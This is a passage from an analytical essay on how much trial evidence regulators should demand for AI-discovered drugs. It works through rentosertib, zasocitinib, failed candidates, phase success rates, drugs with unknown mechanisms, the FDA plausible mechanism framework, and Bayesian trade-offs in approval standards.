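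The most common side effects were diarrhoea and abnormal liver tests. PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), from the hospital that led the trial, reports that each affected 14.8% of the 54 people on the drug, which is eight people. The problems went away when patients stopped taking it. But if rentosertib seriously harms one person in a hundred, there was a better than even chance that the trial would include no such case. Twelve weeks was also far too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

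A good 12-week result can be misleading, as it was for bexotegrast, another IPF drug. In an early trial, 89 people took bexotegrast and 31 took a placebo. Those on the drug lost less lung capacity over 12 weeks, and side effects were about equally common in both groups. Its maker, Pliant, then began a much larger trial, but stopped it in 2025 because of an imbalance between the groups in harmful events related to the disease. Fierce Biotech's *Pliant ends lung disease program after assessing rise in adverse events* reports that Pliant still saw evidence of a benefit, but judged that the risks outweighed it at both doses. Releasing bexotegrast after the first trial would have exposed patients to those risks.

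For *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*, Saintsing interviewed Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who had no part in the rentosertib trial. Cruwys was cautiously optimistic about TNIK, but pointed out that Insilico had relied on the same kinds of data and laboratory models as the rest of the industry, and that most IPF drugs chosen that way had failed in later trials. Cruwys also asked why rentosertib seemed to add nothing for patients already taking nintedanib or pirfenidone. Insilico, however, says the trend was similar whether or not patients took those drugs. Only about half did, roughly nine in each group, so the trial can't show who is right.

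The next trial should be much more informative. In July 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a Phase 3 trial comparing rentosertib with a placebo in 320 people over 52 weeks at 47 centres in China. The main outcome is the yearly rate at which patients lose lung capacity, according to the trade magazine Respiratory Therapy. The first patient received a dose in September, and AIAIAI.FYI lists the main results as due in October 2029. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported that Insilico skipped the medium-sized trial that companies often run first to settle the dose. A small American Phase 2a trial is separate from this one.

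The rentosertib trial, with 320 people, is small by the standards of this disease. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) describes a 52-week Phase 3 trial of another IPF drug, admilparant, in about 1,255 people. The lower dose significantly slowed the loss of lung capacity. The higher dose appeared to slow it too, but the result was not statistically significant, even with around 400 people in each group. The rentosertib trial could detect a large effect, but it might miss a modest one, and it is probably too small to show whether the drug prolongs life.

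### Zasocitinib and the argument over the label

The evidence for zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill, is much stronger. Its sponsor, Takeda, applied for approval with Phase 3 data from nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). In the two main trials, about 70% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. AJMC (2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of patients on the drug had completely clear skin, and that more than 90% of the people who responded still benefited at week 60. The most common side effects were colds, other infections of the nose and throat, and acne. The FDA has given the application a priority review, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the decision date.

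Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, an enzyme that helps drive inflammation. An earlier TYK2 drug, deucravacitinib (Sotyktu), had won approval for psoriasis in 2022, so Takeda had good reason to think that blocking the enzyme would help. A trial comparing the two drugs directly suggests that a better molecule could help more. Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, reports that 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributes the difference to zasocitinib's more selective action on TYK2 and longer-lasting effect.

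This is good evidence that computers can help chemists improve on an existing drug. It doesn't test whether AI can find a new target that matters, because the target was already known.

How much credit AI deserves is also debatable. World Pharma Today, a trade publication, described zasocitinib as a compound that Nimbus found "with the help of AI". But Nimbus's research head, Peter Tummino, objected in PharmaVoice to the phrase "first AI-approved drug", given that the compound dates from 2020. Much of the work was physics-based simulation, which calculates how strongly a molecule will stick to a protein from the forces between their atoms. Chemists were using these simulations long before the recent boom in AI. Nimbus also used machine learning, which finds patterns in past examples.

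The success rate of AI-discovered drugs depends on which drugs are given that label. Nimbus developed zasocitinib using simulation software from Schrödinger, whose own leukaemia drug, SGR-2921, failed. The two drugs came from similar methods, so anyone who counts zasocitinib as a success for AI should also count SGR-2921 as a failure.

### Drugs that failed

Schrödinger was testing SGR-2921 in a Phase 1 trial for people whose acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-moving blood cancer, had returned or resisted treatment. In August 2025 the company ended development after two patients died and it concluded that the drug had contributed to their deaths. Software can design a molecule that fits its target very well, but blocking that target may still be dangerous, especially for people who are already very ill. Patients with few options left may ask for a drug while it is still in Phase 1.

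Several other AI-discovered drugs have failed for different reasons.

| Drug | Disease | What AI did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Designed the molecule | Dropped after Phase 1 |
| SGR-2921 | Acute myeloid leukaemia | Helped to design the molecule | Halted in Phase 1 after two deaths |
| VRG50635 | ALS | Chose the target | Failed in an early trial |
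| BEN-2293 | Eczema | Chose the target | Did not beat placebo in Phase 2a |
| REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Matched an existing compound to the disease | Dropped after Phase 2 |

Bilodeau counts VRG50635, an ALS drug from Verge Genomics, among the field's high-profile setbacks. Its failure is a reminder to ALS patients that an AI-chosen target can fail as easily as any other in a disease for which nearly every drug has failed.

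REC-994 is the most useful comparison for rentosertib. It had been the lead programme of its developer, Recursion (Santoro, 2026, in ProMarket). Early brain scans hinted that the highest dose was shrinking patients' lesions, but the effect didn't hold up with longer treatment. If regulators had released REC-994 based on the early scans, patients would already have been taking it when the longer-term results failed to support it.

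These failures don't show that AI is worse than older methods at finding drugs, since about fourteen in fifteen drugs that enter Phase 1 never reach the market. To find out whether AI does better, researchers have to count the successes and failures together.

### Success rates, phase by phase

In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues made the first serious attempt to measure how often drugs from companies built around AI succeed in trials. Their analysis, led by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), found that 21 of the 24 drugs that had finished Phase 1 had succeeded, but only 4 of the 10 that had finished Phase 2. The IQVIA Institute's newer analysis, which Roland summarises, compares AI-enabled programmes at small companies with other programmes at small companies over the most recent three years.

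| Group | Phase 1 success | Phase 2 success |
|---|---|---|
| All programmes, 2014 to 2023 (Chancellor) | 47% | 28% |
| AI-discovered drugs, 2024 (Jayatunga and colleagues) | 88% | 40% |
| AI-enabled programmes at small companies, 2026 (Roland) | 75% | About the same as similar companies |

The rows use different definitions, so the fall from 88% to 75% doesn't mean AI got worse. Both analyses found a clear advantage in Phase 1 and none in Phase 2. BCG put the normal Phase 2 rate at about 40%, while Chancellor put it at 28%. Neither group had enough Phase 3 results to analyse.

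If Jayatunga's Phase 1 rate held up and nothing else changed, a new drug's chance of reaching the market would rise from 6.7% to about 12% on Chancellor's figures. BCG's own estimate was similar, a rise from 5–10% to 9–18%. This would benefit companies and, eventually, patients, who would have more working drugs to choose from.

An AI origin would make no difference to a patient asking for a drug that has already passed Phase 1. Suppose that 100 drugs of each kind enter Phase 1, and that 47 of the ordinary drugs and 88 of the AI-discovered drugs pass. If 28% of the survivors in each group then pass Phase 2, a patient choosing among those survivors has the same chance of picking a successful drug from either group. Right-to-try laws apply only after Phase 1, and most requests for early release come later still. The only advantage AI-discovered drugs have shown is a higher Phase 1 pass rate,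 which doesn't help a patient choose among drugs that have already passed.

Roland draws a more encouraging conclusion from the Phase 2 figures. If AI were only helping weak drugs get through Phase 1, those drugs would fail in Phase 2 and lower the success rate. That hasn't happened, so the extra drugs getting through seem to be about as good as the rest. The argument is sound, but it shows only that AI-discovered drugs do no worse in Phase 2 than other drugs.

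### Why safety can improve without effectiveness

As Santoro argues, AI is much better at avoiding a bad molecule than at avoiding a wrong idea about the disease. Chemists have tested huge numbers of compounds for properties such as whether they dissolve, how fast the liver breaks them down and whether they bind to proteins other than their target. A program can learn from those results and discard bad molecules before they are tested in people, which should help in Phase 1.

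Far less data exists on whether blocking a particular protein will change the course of a human disease. Only a trial in patients can show this for certain, and nobody has run one for most proteins. A program that chooses a new target therefore has to work mainly from cells, animals, tissue samples and published papers, the same sources that have misled human researchers for decades.

Part of the Phase 1 advantage may have little to do with AI. The largest group of programmes in the IQVIA analysis used AI to design molecules, typically for targets that biologists already knew. Other companies may already have found that blocking such a target is reasonably safe, which would improve the odds for any new molecule aimed at it, whether or not AI designed it. An existing drug matched to a new disease has even better odds because people have taken it before. Passing Phase 1 also depends on the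 company deciding to continue, and a young company whose investors are waiting for good news has a strong reason to continue.

The label can distort the figures as well. Companies decide for themselves whether to advertise AI's role, and may be more likely to do so once a drug is doing well. IQVIA tried to avoid this by checking that AI was involved in each programme, but that left a small sample. BCG's samples were so small that chance alone is a serious problem. With 21 successes out of 24, the true Phase 1 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97%, which is still well above 47%. With 4 out of 10, the true Phase 2 rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so AI-discovered drugs could be half as likely as ordinary ones to pass Phase 2, or twice as likely.

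Nobody has found that AI-discovered drugs succeed more often in Phase 2, but a moderate advantage could easily exist. For now, a regulator estimating a drug's chance of success should start from the usual rate for drugs at the same stage in the same disease, then adjust it for what is known about the drug's target. This estimate helps determine how much further proof to ask for, but AI's involvement alone gives little reason to change it.

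### How to tell whether newer systems do better

AI developers can fairly object that all these figures describe old technology. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and volunteers were taking rentosertib by 2022. AI has improved a great deal since then, and newer systems may be much better at working out which proteins matter in a disease. But a drug designed in 2026 is unlikely to finish Phase 2 much before 2030, so the evidence will always lag several years behind the software.

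The most direct evidence that an AI origin makes a drug more likely to work would be a higher Phase 2 success rate, especially for drugs whose targets AI had chosen. Detecting an increase would take more results than anyone has yet. If the true rate had risen from 28% to 40%, researchers would need about 115 completed Phase 2 programmes to have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement. If it had doubled to 56%, they would need only 20 to 25. Researchers could therefore detect a dramatic improvement fairly soon but might miss a modest one for many years.

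A fair comparison would also require researchers to decide which drugs count as AI-discovered before they know the results, and to compare each with ordinary drugs for similar diseases, separating drugs with familiar targets from those with new ones. The FDA could make this easier by asking every sponsor, when it applies to begin human trials, to state whether AI chose the target, designed the molecule or matched an existing drug to the disease. A company could not then drop the label after a failure or add it after a success.

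Using records of thousands of drug programmes, Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. A regulator has much better grounds for optimism about a drug with such evidence than about one whose sponsor says only that AI found it. If AI is good at choosing targets, a similar study should eventually be able to show it.

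A regulator would learn much less from one success in Phase 3. If rentosertib works, doctors will know that blocking TNIK helps people with IPF, and Insilico's methods will deserve more confidence. But other companies use different programs and data, and even a poor method of choosing targets will sometimes lead to a good one.

It would be faster to test AI systems by having them predict the results of trials already under way. Hundreds of Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials finish every year, and most involve drugs that AI had no part in discovering, so researchers wouldn't have to wait for AI-discovered drugs to finish testing. Insilico already has a program intended to predict trial outcomes. Developers could publish a probability for each trial before anyone knows the result, and independent researchers could check whether drugs given a 70% chance succeed about 70% of the time. They would also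 have to check that the system's predictions were more accurate than predictions based only on past success rates for each disease and phase. If a system passed this test over several hundred trials, regulators would have a reason to take its predictions about new drugs seriously.

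## Judging a drug whose mechanism is not understood

Discovery by AI is little reason to expect more of a drug, and some people expect less because many AI systems can't explain their choices. Doctors may also be uneasy about a drug when nobody knows its mechanism of action, the chain of biological events that produces its effect. Neither worry should stop a regulator from approving a drug if good trials have shown that patients live longer or feel better on it. The mechanism matters more when the trials are small or short, or rely on an indirect measure, and those are usually the only trials available when patients ask for a drug early.

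### What can be unknown

People who call an AI-discovered drug a "black box" may mean one of three things. The first is that nobody can say why the program chose the molecule. A neural network can score millions of compounds using patterns that no chemist can follow. But once chemists have made the molecule, they can study its structure and what it binds to, as they would with any other drug. How the program chose the molecule makes no difference to what it does in patients' bodies, so not knowing why it was chosen does no harm if the drug is tested in a good trial.

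Before the trial, the basis for the program's recommendation matters, because it may be a misleading pattern. One neural network, trained on hospital records to predict deaths from pneumonia, rated people with asthma less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, and the extra care was saving them. A program that searched the same records for new uses of old drugs might well propose asthma inhalers as a treatment for pneumonia. A randomised trial would expose the mistake, but a patient who took the drug before the trial would be relying on the pattern alone.

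People who say a drug's mechanism is not understood may mean that the biology of its target is poorly known, as it was when Insilico chose TNIK for rentosertib. A large trial could answer the main question about the target by showing that people on the drug keep more of their lung capacity and live longer, but it couldn't show what blocking the protein does to other organs over ten years.

People who say a drug's mechanism is not understood may mean that it works in trials but nobody knows how. In that case, the trials have shown that it helps people like those who took part. Doctors still have to work out who else it might help, what dose is best and which rare harms to watch for, all of which are harder without knowing the mechanism.

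### Approved drugs that nobody can fully explain

Doctors have used lithium to treat mania since 1949, when the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that it calmed his patients. The FDA approved it in 1970. Researchers still disagree about how lithium steadies mood and how paracetamol relieves pain. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s. Scientists have found several proteins that these drugs act on, but they can't fully explain how this makes a person unconscious.

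American law allows the FDA to approve a drug whose mechanism is unknown. The statute requires evidence that the drug has the effect its label claims, but not an explanation of why it does. If the mechanism is unknown, the FDA's labelling rules require the label to say so.

These examples offer only limited reassurance about a new drug. Doctors can see without a trial that an anaesthetic has put a patient to sleep, and they have watched people take lithium and paracetamol for decades. A new ALS drug has neither an obvious effect nor a long record, so doctors have to rely much more on its trials to judge it.

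### Testing or explanation

In 2019 Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that doctors should care more about whether an AI system is accurate than whether anyone can explain it. He was writing about software that makes diagnoses and predictions, but much of his argument applies to drugs too. He pointed out that we expect engineers to explain why a bridge will stand because they understand nearly all the forces acting on it. Doctors know far less about the causes of disease, so their explanations are often wrong. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that they were wrong. London concluded that patients can die if doctors reject a more accurate system because no one can explain it. He would limit each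 system to the tasks on which researchers have tested it.

London's argument gives more reason to trust drug trials than to trust the programs that choose the drugs. Researchers can test diagnostic software in an afternoon on thousands of old scans with known diagnoses. A program that chooses drug targets has no comparable record of accuracy yet, because so few of its choices have finished Phase 2 trials.

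The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson had defended a more demanding view in 2007. They argued that to establish causation in medicine, researchers need both evidence that outcomes differ and evidence of a mechanism that could produce the difference. A difference in outcomes may be due to chance or bias, and a real mechanism may be too weak to matter or may be cancelled out by something else in the body.

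In a trial published in the BMJ in 2001, Leonard Leibovici, an Israeli doctor, took the records of 3,393 people who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections and randomly divided them into two groups. Someone then said a prayer for one group, four to ten years after the patients had been ill. That group turned out to have had shorter fevers and hospital stays, and both differences were statistically significant. Hardly anyone concluded that prayer can change the past, because no known mechanism would allow it.

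A pill, by contrast, could affect the body in thousands of ways once its chemicals enter the blood, so failing to identify its mechanism is little reason to think it has none. Williamson has since accepted that a sufficiently good trial can be evidence that some mechanism exists. The two views therefore lead to nearly the same decision about a drug with excellent trials, but to different decisions when the trial is borderline, as it was for AMX0035.

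Science-Based Medicine, a blog written by doctors and scientists, argues that the less plausible a claim is, the more evidence it should need. The FDA takes a similar position in its June 2026 draft on substantial evidence. It says that one trial at the usual 2.5% threshold may not protect enough against a false positive if the drug seemed unlikely to work before the trial, perhaps because nobody understands the disease or the drug's mechanism.

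The share of positive results that are false depends partly on how many of the tested drugs work. Suppose a final trial detects 90% of the drugs that work and wrongly passes 2.5% of those that don't. If half of the drugs entering such trials work, fewer than 3% of the positive results will be false. If only one in twenty works, about a third will be false. Tightening the threshold from 2.5% to 0.1% would bring that share down to about 2%, but each trial would need more patients to detect 90% of the working drugs.

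When a drug's mechanism is unknown, its developer also can't cite confirmatory evidence from drugs that work in the same way, so the drug's own trial must be more persuasive. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that when Makary and Prasad made a single trial the FDA's default, they kept the option of requiring two for a drug with a "nebulous" mechanism.

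### CAST: a convincing mechanism that misled doctors

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if they had frequent extra heartbeats. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats. Doctors therefore expected the drugs to prevent sudden deaths, and many prescribed them before anyone had tested whether they did.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began assigning patients in June 1987. According to the trial's entry in a database run by Veeva, researchers first gave everyone an active drug to see who responded, then randomly assigned only the responders to a drug or a placebo. The trial therefore compared survival among people in whom the drugs had already done what they were supposed to do.

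In April 1989 the researchers stopped both drugs because too many people taking them were dying. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) gives the causes of death after an average of 10 months, and Journal Watch (1991) gives the totals.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 people) | Placebo (743 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
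| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate, causing about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The researchers kept testing a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that too in August 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 people on moricizine died or suffered a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

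Drug companies already had records of more than 3,000 people who had taken encainide or flecainide, and *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) reports that those records had shown no sign of the danger. One likely reason is that people with damaged hearts often die anyway, so a doctor whose patient died while taking flecainide would naturally blame the heart disease.

When the researchers published the death figures, they still could not explain the extra deaths, but the figures were enough to show that the drugs were dangerous. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) advises doctors to abandon any treatment meant only to suppress mild extra beats after a heart attack.

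Someone who sides with Russo and Williamson could reply that the cardiologists needed to understand the mechanism better. Both drugs slow the electrical signals that make the heart beat, and many cardiologists now think that in a scarred heart this can set off a fatal rhythm. Knowing that in 1985 would have saved lives. But the cardiologists of 1985 thought they understood the mechanism well enough, and they learned only from the trial that they didn't.

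### Where knowing the mechanism helps

CAST shows that surrogate endpoints can mislead, because doctors had treated the extra beats as a stand-in for the risk of death. To choose a good surrogate, researchers need to know how the disease harms people and whether the drug interrupts that process. The same problem arises with amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. If nobody knows how a drug works, it is very hard to tell which scan or blood test would predict its benefits, so its trials will usually have to measure clinical endpoints, which takes longer.

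A known mechanism can also justify giving a drug to people who were not in its trials. Ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, helps a faulty protein channel in patients' cells stay open. In 2017 the FDA extended its approval from 10 mutations to 33, largely because laboratory tests showed that cells with the extra mutations responded to it. Some of those mutations are too rare for separate trials. If nobody knows how a drug works, it is safe to assume only that it helps people like those in its trials.

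Doses are easier to set when researchers know the drug's target, because they can measure how completely each dose blocks it and choose the lowest one that blocks enough. Otherwise, they have to try different doses and see how patients do. Doctors learned to use lithium this way, and they still check patients' blood regularly because the helpful dose is close to the poisonous one.

Understanding a drug's mechanism can also give early warning of harm. In 1999 pharmacologists suggested that rofecoxib (Vioxx), a new painkiller, might raise the risk of heart attacks because it lowered the level of a substance that helps to prevent blood clots. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a randomised trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Researchers knew from the mechanism what to look for, but they needed a trial to confirm the harm. When a drug's mechanism is unknown,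 they don't know which harms to look for first, so a regulator has more reason to insist on long follow-up.

### Baby KJ and the plausible mechanism framework

One of the FDA's routes to approval relies on a known mechanism. Prasad and Makary (2025) proposed it in *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway* for treatments tailored to one patient or a handful, too few for a randomised trial. Their main example was a baby known as KJ.

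KJ was born with CPS1 deficiency, a genetic disease in which the liver can't process protein properly, so ammonia builds up in the blood and damages the brain. Doctors in Philadelphia designed a gene editor to correct KJ's particular mutation. Guide RNA led the editor to the right place in the DNA, and tiny fatty particles carried both into the liver. *FDA leaders propose new ‘plausible mechanism’ pathway for bespoke medicines* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that the FDA processed the application within a week. The agency authorised the treatment as compassionate use for a single patient, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2025). After three doses, KJ could handle more protein and was healthier overall.

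KJ's case was stronger evidence than most single-patient cases, which usually prove very little without a comparison group. The doctors knew exactly which fault was causing the disease, babies with severe CPS1 deficiency don't normally recover on their own, and the treatment had edited 42% of liver cells in mice. But the evidence from KJ was indirect. The doctors did not take a liver sample to confirm the edit because doing so would have been risky, and KJ was also on a special diet and other medicines.

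In February 2026 the agency published a draft guidance, FDA's *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). By Arnold & Porter's account, a sponsor must meet five conditions:

1. A specific genetic, cellular or molecular fault causes the disease.
2. The treatment acts on that fault or on a closely connected step.
3. Researchers know how the disease develops without treatment.
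4. Tests confirm that the treatment reached or edited its target.
5. Patients do better.

The last condition requires the sponsor to have a good theory and also to show that neither another treatment nor the normal ups and downs of the disease could reasonably explain the improvement. The legal standard of substantial evidence stays the same, but the sponsor can meet it with much less testing than usual. Ropes & Gray (2026) explain that the first trial in people can be the main evidence for approval, and that researchers may be able to compare patients with their own earlier condition instead of using a control group. After approval, the sponsor must keep collecting safety data and, if the benefit might fade, evidence that the treatment still works.

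The mechanism matters even more once the FDA has approved a product. A company could then add new versions of a gene editor, aimed at other mutations, based on a well-supported mechanism, so a patient might receive a version that nobody had taken before. A further draft in October 2026 sets out how developers could test several versions under one application, according to RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products*. Jensen (2026), in *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*, describes the draft as a framework for therapies that help different groups of patients with the same disease.

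Rare disease advocates welcomed the original proposal, but BioCentury's *Makary’s plausible mechanism pathway praised as positive step, criticized for vagueness* (2025) reports complaints that it was unclear. The most serious criticism is about how widely the framework might be applied. Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of the FDA's drug centre, said it "could really apply to any diseases, even common" ones, if they met the criteria. In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe support the framework for patients with extremely rare mutations but fear that wider use would lower the FDA's standards. They also object that the agency first announced the policy in a journal article, bypassing its own rules for issuing guidance.

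The worry about common diseases is justified, because they usually have enough patients for a randomised trial and seldom have one clear cause. Doctors who prescribed encainide for a common problem had a plausible mechanism and tests confirming that the drug did what they expected. A known genetic cause isn't always enough either. Researchers designed eteplirsen around the genetic cause of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, yet the boys in its trial still made very little dystrophin.

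The comparison with untreated patients is another weak point. ISPE (2026), a society of researchers who study the effects of medicines in large populations, asked the FDA to specify that data on the untreated disease should be contemporary. If general care has improved, patients today will do better than patients did twenty years ago, and a useless treatment could appear to work.

Some companies have the opposite complaint, that the FDA may be less flexible than the draft suggests. Ropes & Gray point out that in the year before the draft appeared, the agency refused several rare-disease treatments that relied on similar evidence, and it asked for randomised trials.

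A treatment with an unexplained effect fits this framework worst, because the sponsor can't show that it acts on the cause of the disease and has no known target to check. Whether AI was involved makes little difference. A guide RNA that a program designed for a known mutation might qualify even if nobody could explain why the program chose that design. But an old drug that a program matched to ALS because of a pattern in hospital records would not qualify if nobody could say why it should help. Patients who want such a drug depend more than anyone on a randomised trial.

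### What the FDA asks of AI models

In January 2025 the FDA published a draft guidance on how sponsors should show that an AI model is credible. It covers models whose results a sponsor uses to support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. One of its examples concerns a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction, so that people in earlier trials had to stay in hospital for monitoring after a dose. The sponsor wants a model to predict which people are at low risk and can go home. It would follow seven steps:

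1. State the question, which here is who can safely go home.
2. Define exactly what the model will do, and whether other evidence will also inform the decision.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a mistake would be. In this case the risk is high, because the model alone decides and a mistake could kill someone.
4. Plan how to test the model, including which data to use and how to measure its accuracy.
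5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this purpose. If it isn't, the sponsor can improve it, add other evidence, give it a smaller role or drop it.

This is close to what London recommended, since the sponsor has to test the model on the specific task it will be used for. But the draft sets no general standard of accuracy, so the sponsor and the agency would have to agree on one each time.

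The draft doesn't cover drug discovery, so a sponsor doesn't have to show that the model that chose a drug's target or designed its molecule is reliable. This exemption is reasonable as long as the drug goes through full trials, which will reveal a bad choice. It becomes a problem if a sponsor uses the model's predictions to argue for a smaller trial or an earlier release. The predictions would then be part of the evidence for a regulatory decision, and the FDA should apply all seven steps to the model.

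The FDA took comments on the draft until April 2025 and does not appear to have issued a final version. People who might have finished it have been leaving. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the agency's chief AI officer, its acting chief information officer and Makary had all left by July 2026. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, says AI is still a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, who used to work on AI policy at the agency, told Bilodeau it was unclear who was now in charge of AI there.

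## Deciding how much proof to require

A regulator has to decide how much proof to require for any drug, whatever its origin or mechanism. A standard that is too low leads to more false approvals, which put drugs that don't work on the market, while one that is too high leads to more false rejections, in which the regulator refuses or delays drugs that do work. No standard rules out both mistakes. The FDA could avoid every false approval by approving nothing, but it would then reject every drug that works.

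False approvals are easier to see than false rejections. When AMX0035 failed its larger trial, anyone could point to the FDA's decision, the drug's price and the thousands of people who had taken it. If the FDA had instead rejected an ALS drug that worked, people would have gone on dying of ALS, as everyone expected, and nobody could have said which of them the drug would have kept alive. The sponsor might well have run out of money and dropped the drug, in which case no later trial would have exposed the mistake. If people blame officials only for the mistakes they can see, officials will tend to ask for too much proof.

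Organised patients can press for earlier access, as ACT UP did outside the FDA's headquarters, but many people with rare or fast-moving diseases have no group to do this. The FDA's June 2026 draft guidance accepts that in some serious diseases "somewhat greater uncertainty about effectiveness" may be better than rejecting or delaying a drug that works, but it gives no figure for how much greater.

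### What a positive trial is worth

A trial's false-positive rate is the chance that a useless drug will pass it, usually 2.5%. Its power is the chance that a working drug will pass, usually 80% or 90%. For a given false-positive rate, a sponsor can raise the power by enrolling more patients.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, give figures for a drug with a small effect, one-eighth of the standard deviation (a measure of how much patients' results vary). With a false-positive rate of 2.5%, a trial of this drug needs 1,345 patients in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect. If the regulator accepted a rate of 20%, about 580 per group would be enough. Alternatively, keeping the larger trial would raise the chance of detecting the effect to 99%. A more lenient standard can therefore give patients an answer sooner or let fewer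 good drugs fail.

To find the chance that a drug works once it has passed, Bayes' rule combines these two figures with the starting odds. If *s* is the starting chance that a drug works and *f* is the false-positive rate, then with 90% power:

chance that a drug works after a positive trial = 0.9*s* ÷ (0.9*s* + *f*(1 − *s*))

If 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, 90 of those will pass trials with 90% power. At a false-positive rate of 2.5%, about 22 of the 900 ineffective drugs will also pass, so 80% of the drugs that pass will work. At a rate of 20%, 180 ineffective drugs will pass, and only a third of the drugs that pass will work.

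| Starting chance that the drug works | After a positive trial, 2.5% false-positive rate | After a positive trial, 20% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 33% |
| 40% | 96% | 75% |

The strongest case for requiring less proof for AI-discovered drugs is that AI may have raised the share of candidates that work. If that share had risen from 10% to 40%, a lenient trial of an AI-discovered drug would be almost as convincing as a strict trial of an ordinary one, with fewer than half the patients. (To match it exactly, the share would have to reach 47%.) But the Phase 2 results so far don't show that the share has risen. If the FDA relaxed the false-positive rate to 20% because it expected better drugs, and the share was still 10%, two out of three drugs that passed would be useless.

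The same arithmetic helps in judging the FDA's decision to make a single trial its default. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, acknowledge that a second trial screens out most of the useless drugs that pass the first. Of 10,000 useless drugs, 250 would pass one trial by luck, but only about 6 would pass two. They argue that this mattered more when companies tested substances without knowing much about their effects. Now, they say, researchers can often trace what a drug does to its target and to the disease, and this evidence provides much of the reassurance that a second trial used to. They also put the cost of one such trial at $30 million to $150 million.

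They think drugs now start with better odds of working. If a drug has a 10% chance of working before it is tested, one positive trial leaves a 20% risk that it is useless, and two leave a risk of less than 1%. If the odds are even, which is roughly the average for drugs entering Phase 3, one positive trial already brings the risk below 3%, so a second adds little. A second trial also gives a working drug another chance to fail. If each trial has 90% power, only 81% of working drugs will pass both.

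The change was smaller in practice than it sounded. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed every novel drug the agency approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one. According to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001, but the result must be "exceptionally compelling" and considerably stronger than the usual threshold. In September 2026, leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position".

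The European rule suits drugs with poor starting odds, because the sponsor must make up for the missing trial with a stronger result. The FDA's June draft is closer to this rule than the word "default" suggests, because a single trial must still be highly persuasive or have strong confirmatory evidence.

### What patients lose by waiting

A drug with a one-in-three chance of working may be worth taking if the disease is bad enough and the drug is fairly safe. Whether a regulator should release it before a final trial depends on what patients would gain in the meantime and what happens if the trial fails.

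Let *p* be the chance that the drug works, *B* the benefit to each patient if it does, and *H* the harm to each patient if it doesn't. Suppose that the same number of people need treatment each year for ten years, and that a trial lasting two years will settle whether the drug works. The average result per patient under each policy is then:

- **Waiting for the trial:** 0.8*pB*. If the drug works, the last eight years' patients benefit. If it doesn't, nobody takes it.
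- **Approving now and never reversing:** *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*. Everyone takes the drug for ten years, whatever the trial finds.
- **Approving now and withdrawing the drug if the trial fails:** *pB* − 0.2(1 − *p*)*H*. If the drug works, everyone benefits. If it doesn't, only the first two years' patients suffer.

Permanent early approval is better than waiting only if 0.2*pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, because it helps two years' patients if the drug works but harms ten years' patients if it doesn't. If the regulator withdraws a failed drug, *pB* need only exceed (1 − *p*)*H*, because the possible benefit and harm fall on the same two years' patients.

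Take a drug with a one-in-three chance of working, which is what the lenient trial left when the starting odds were 10%. Say that it adds a year of life if it works (*B* = 1) and costs three months if it doesn't (*H* = 0.25). With 1,000 patients a year, the results are:

| Policy | If the drug works | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the trial | 8,000 years gained | No change | 2,667 years gained |
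| Approve permanently | 10,000 years gained | 2,500 years lost | 1,667 years gained |
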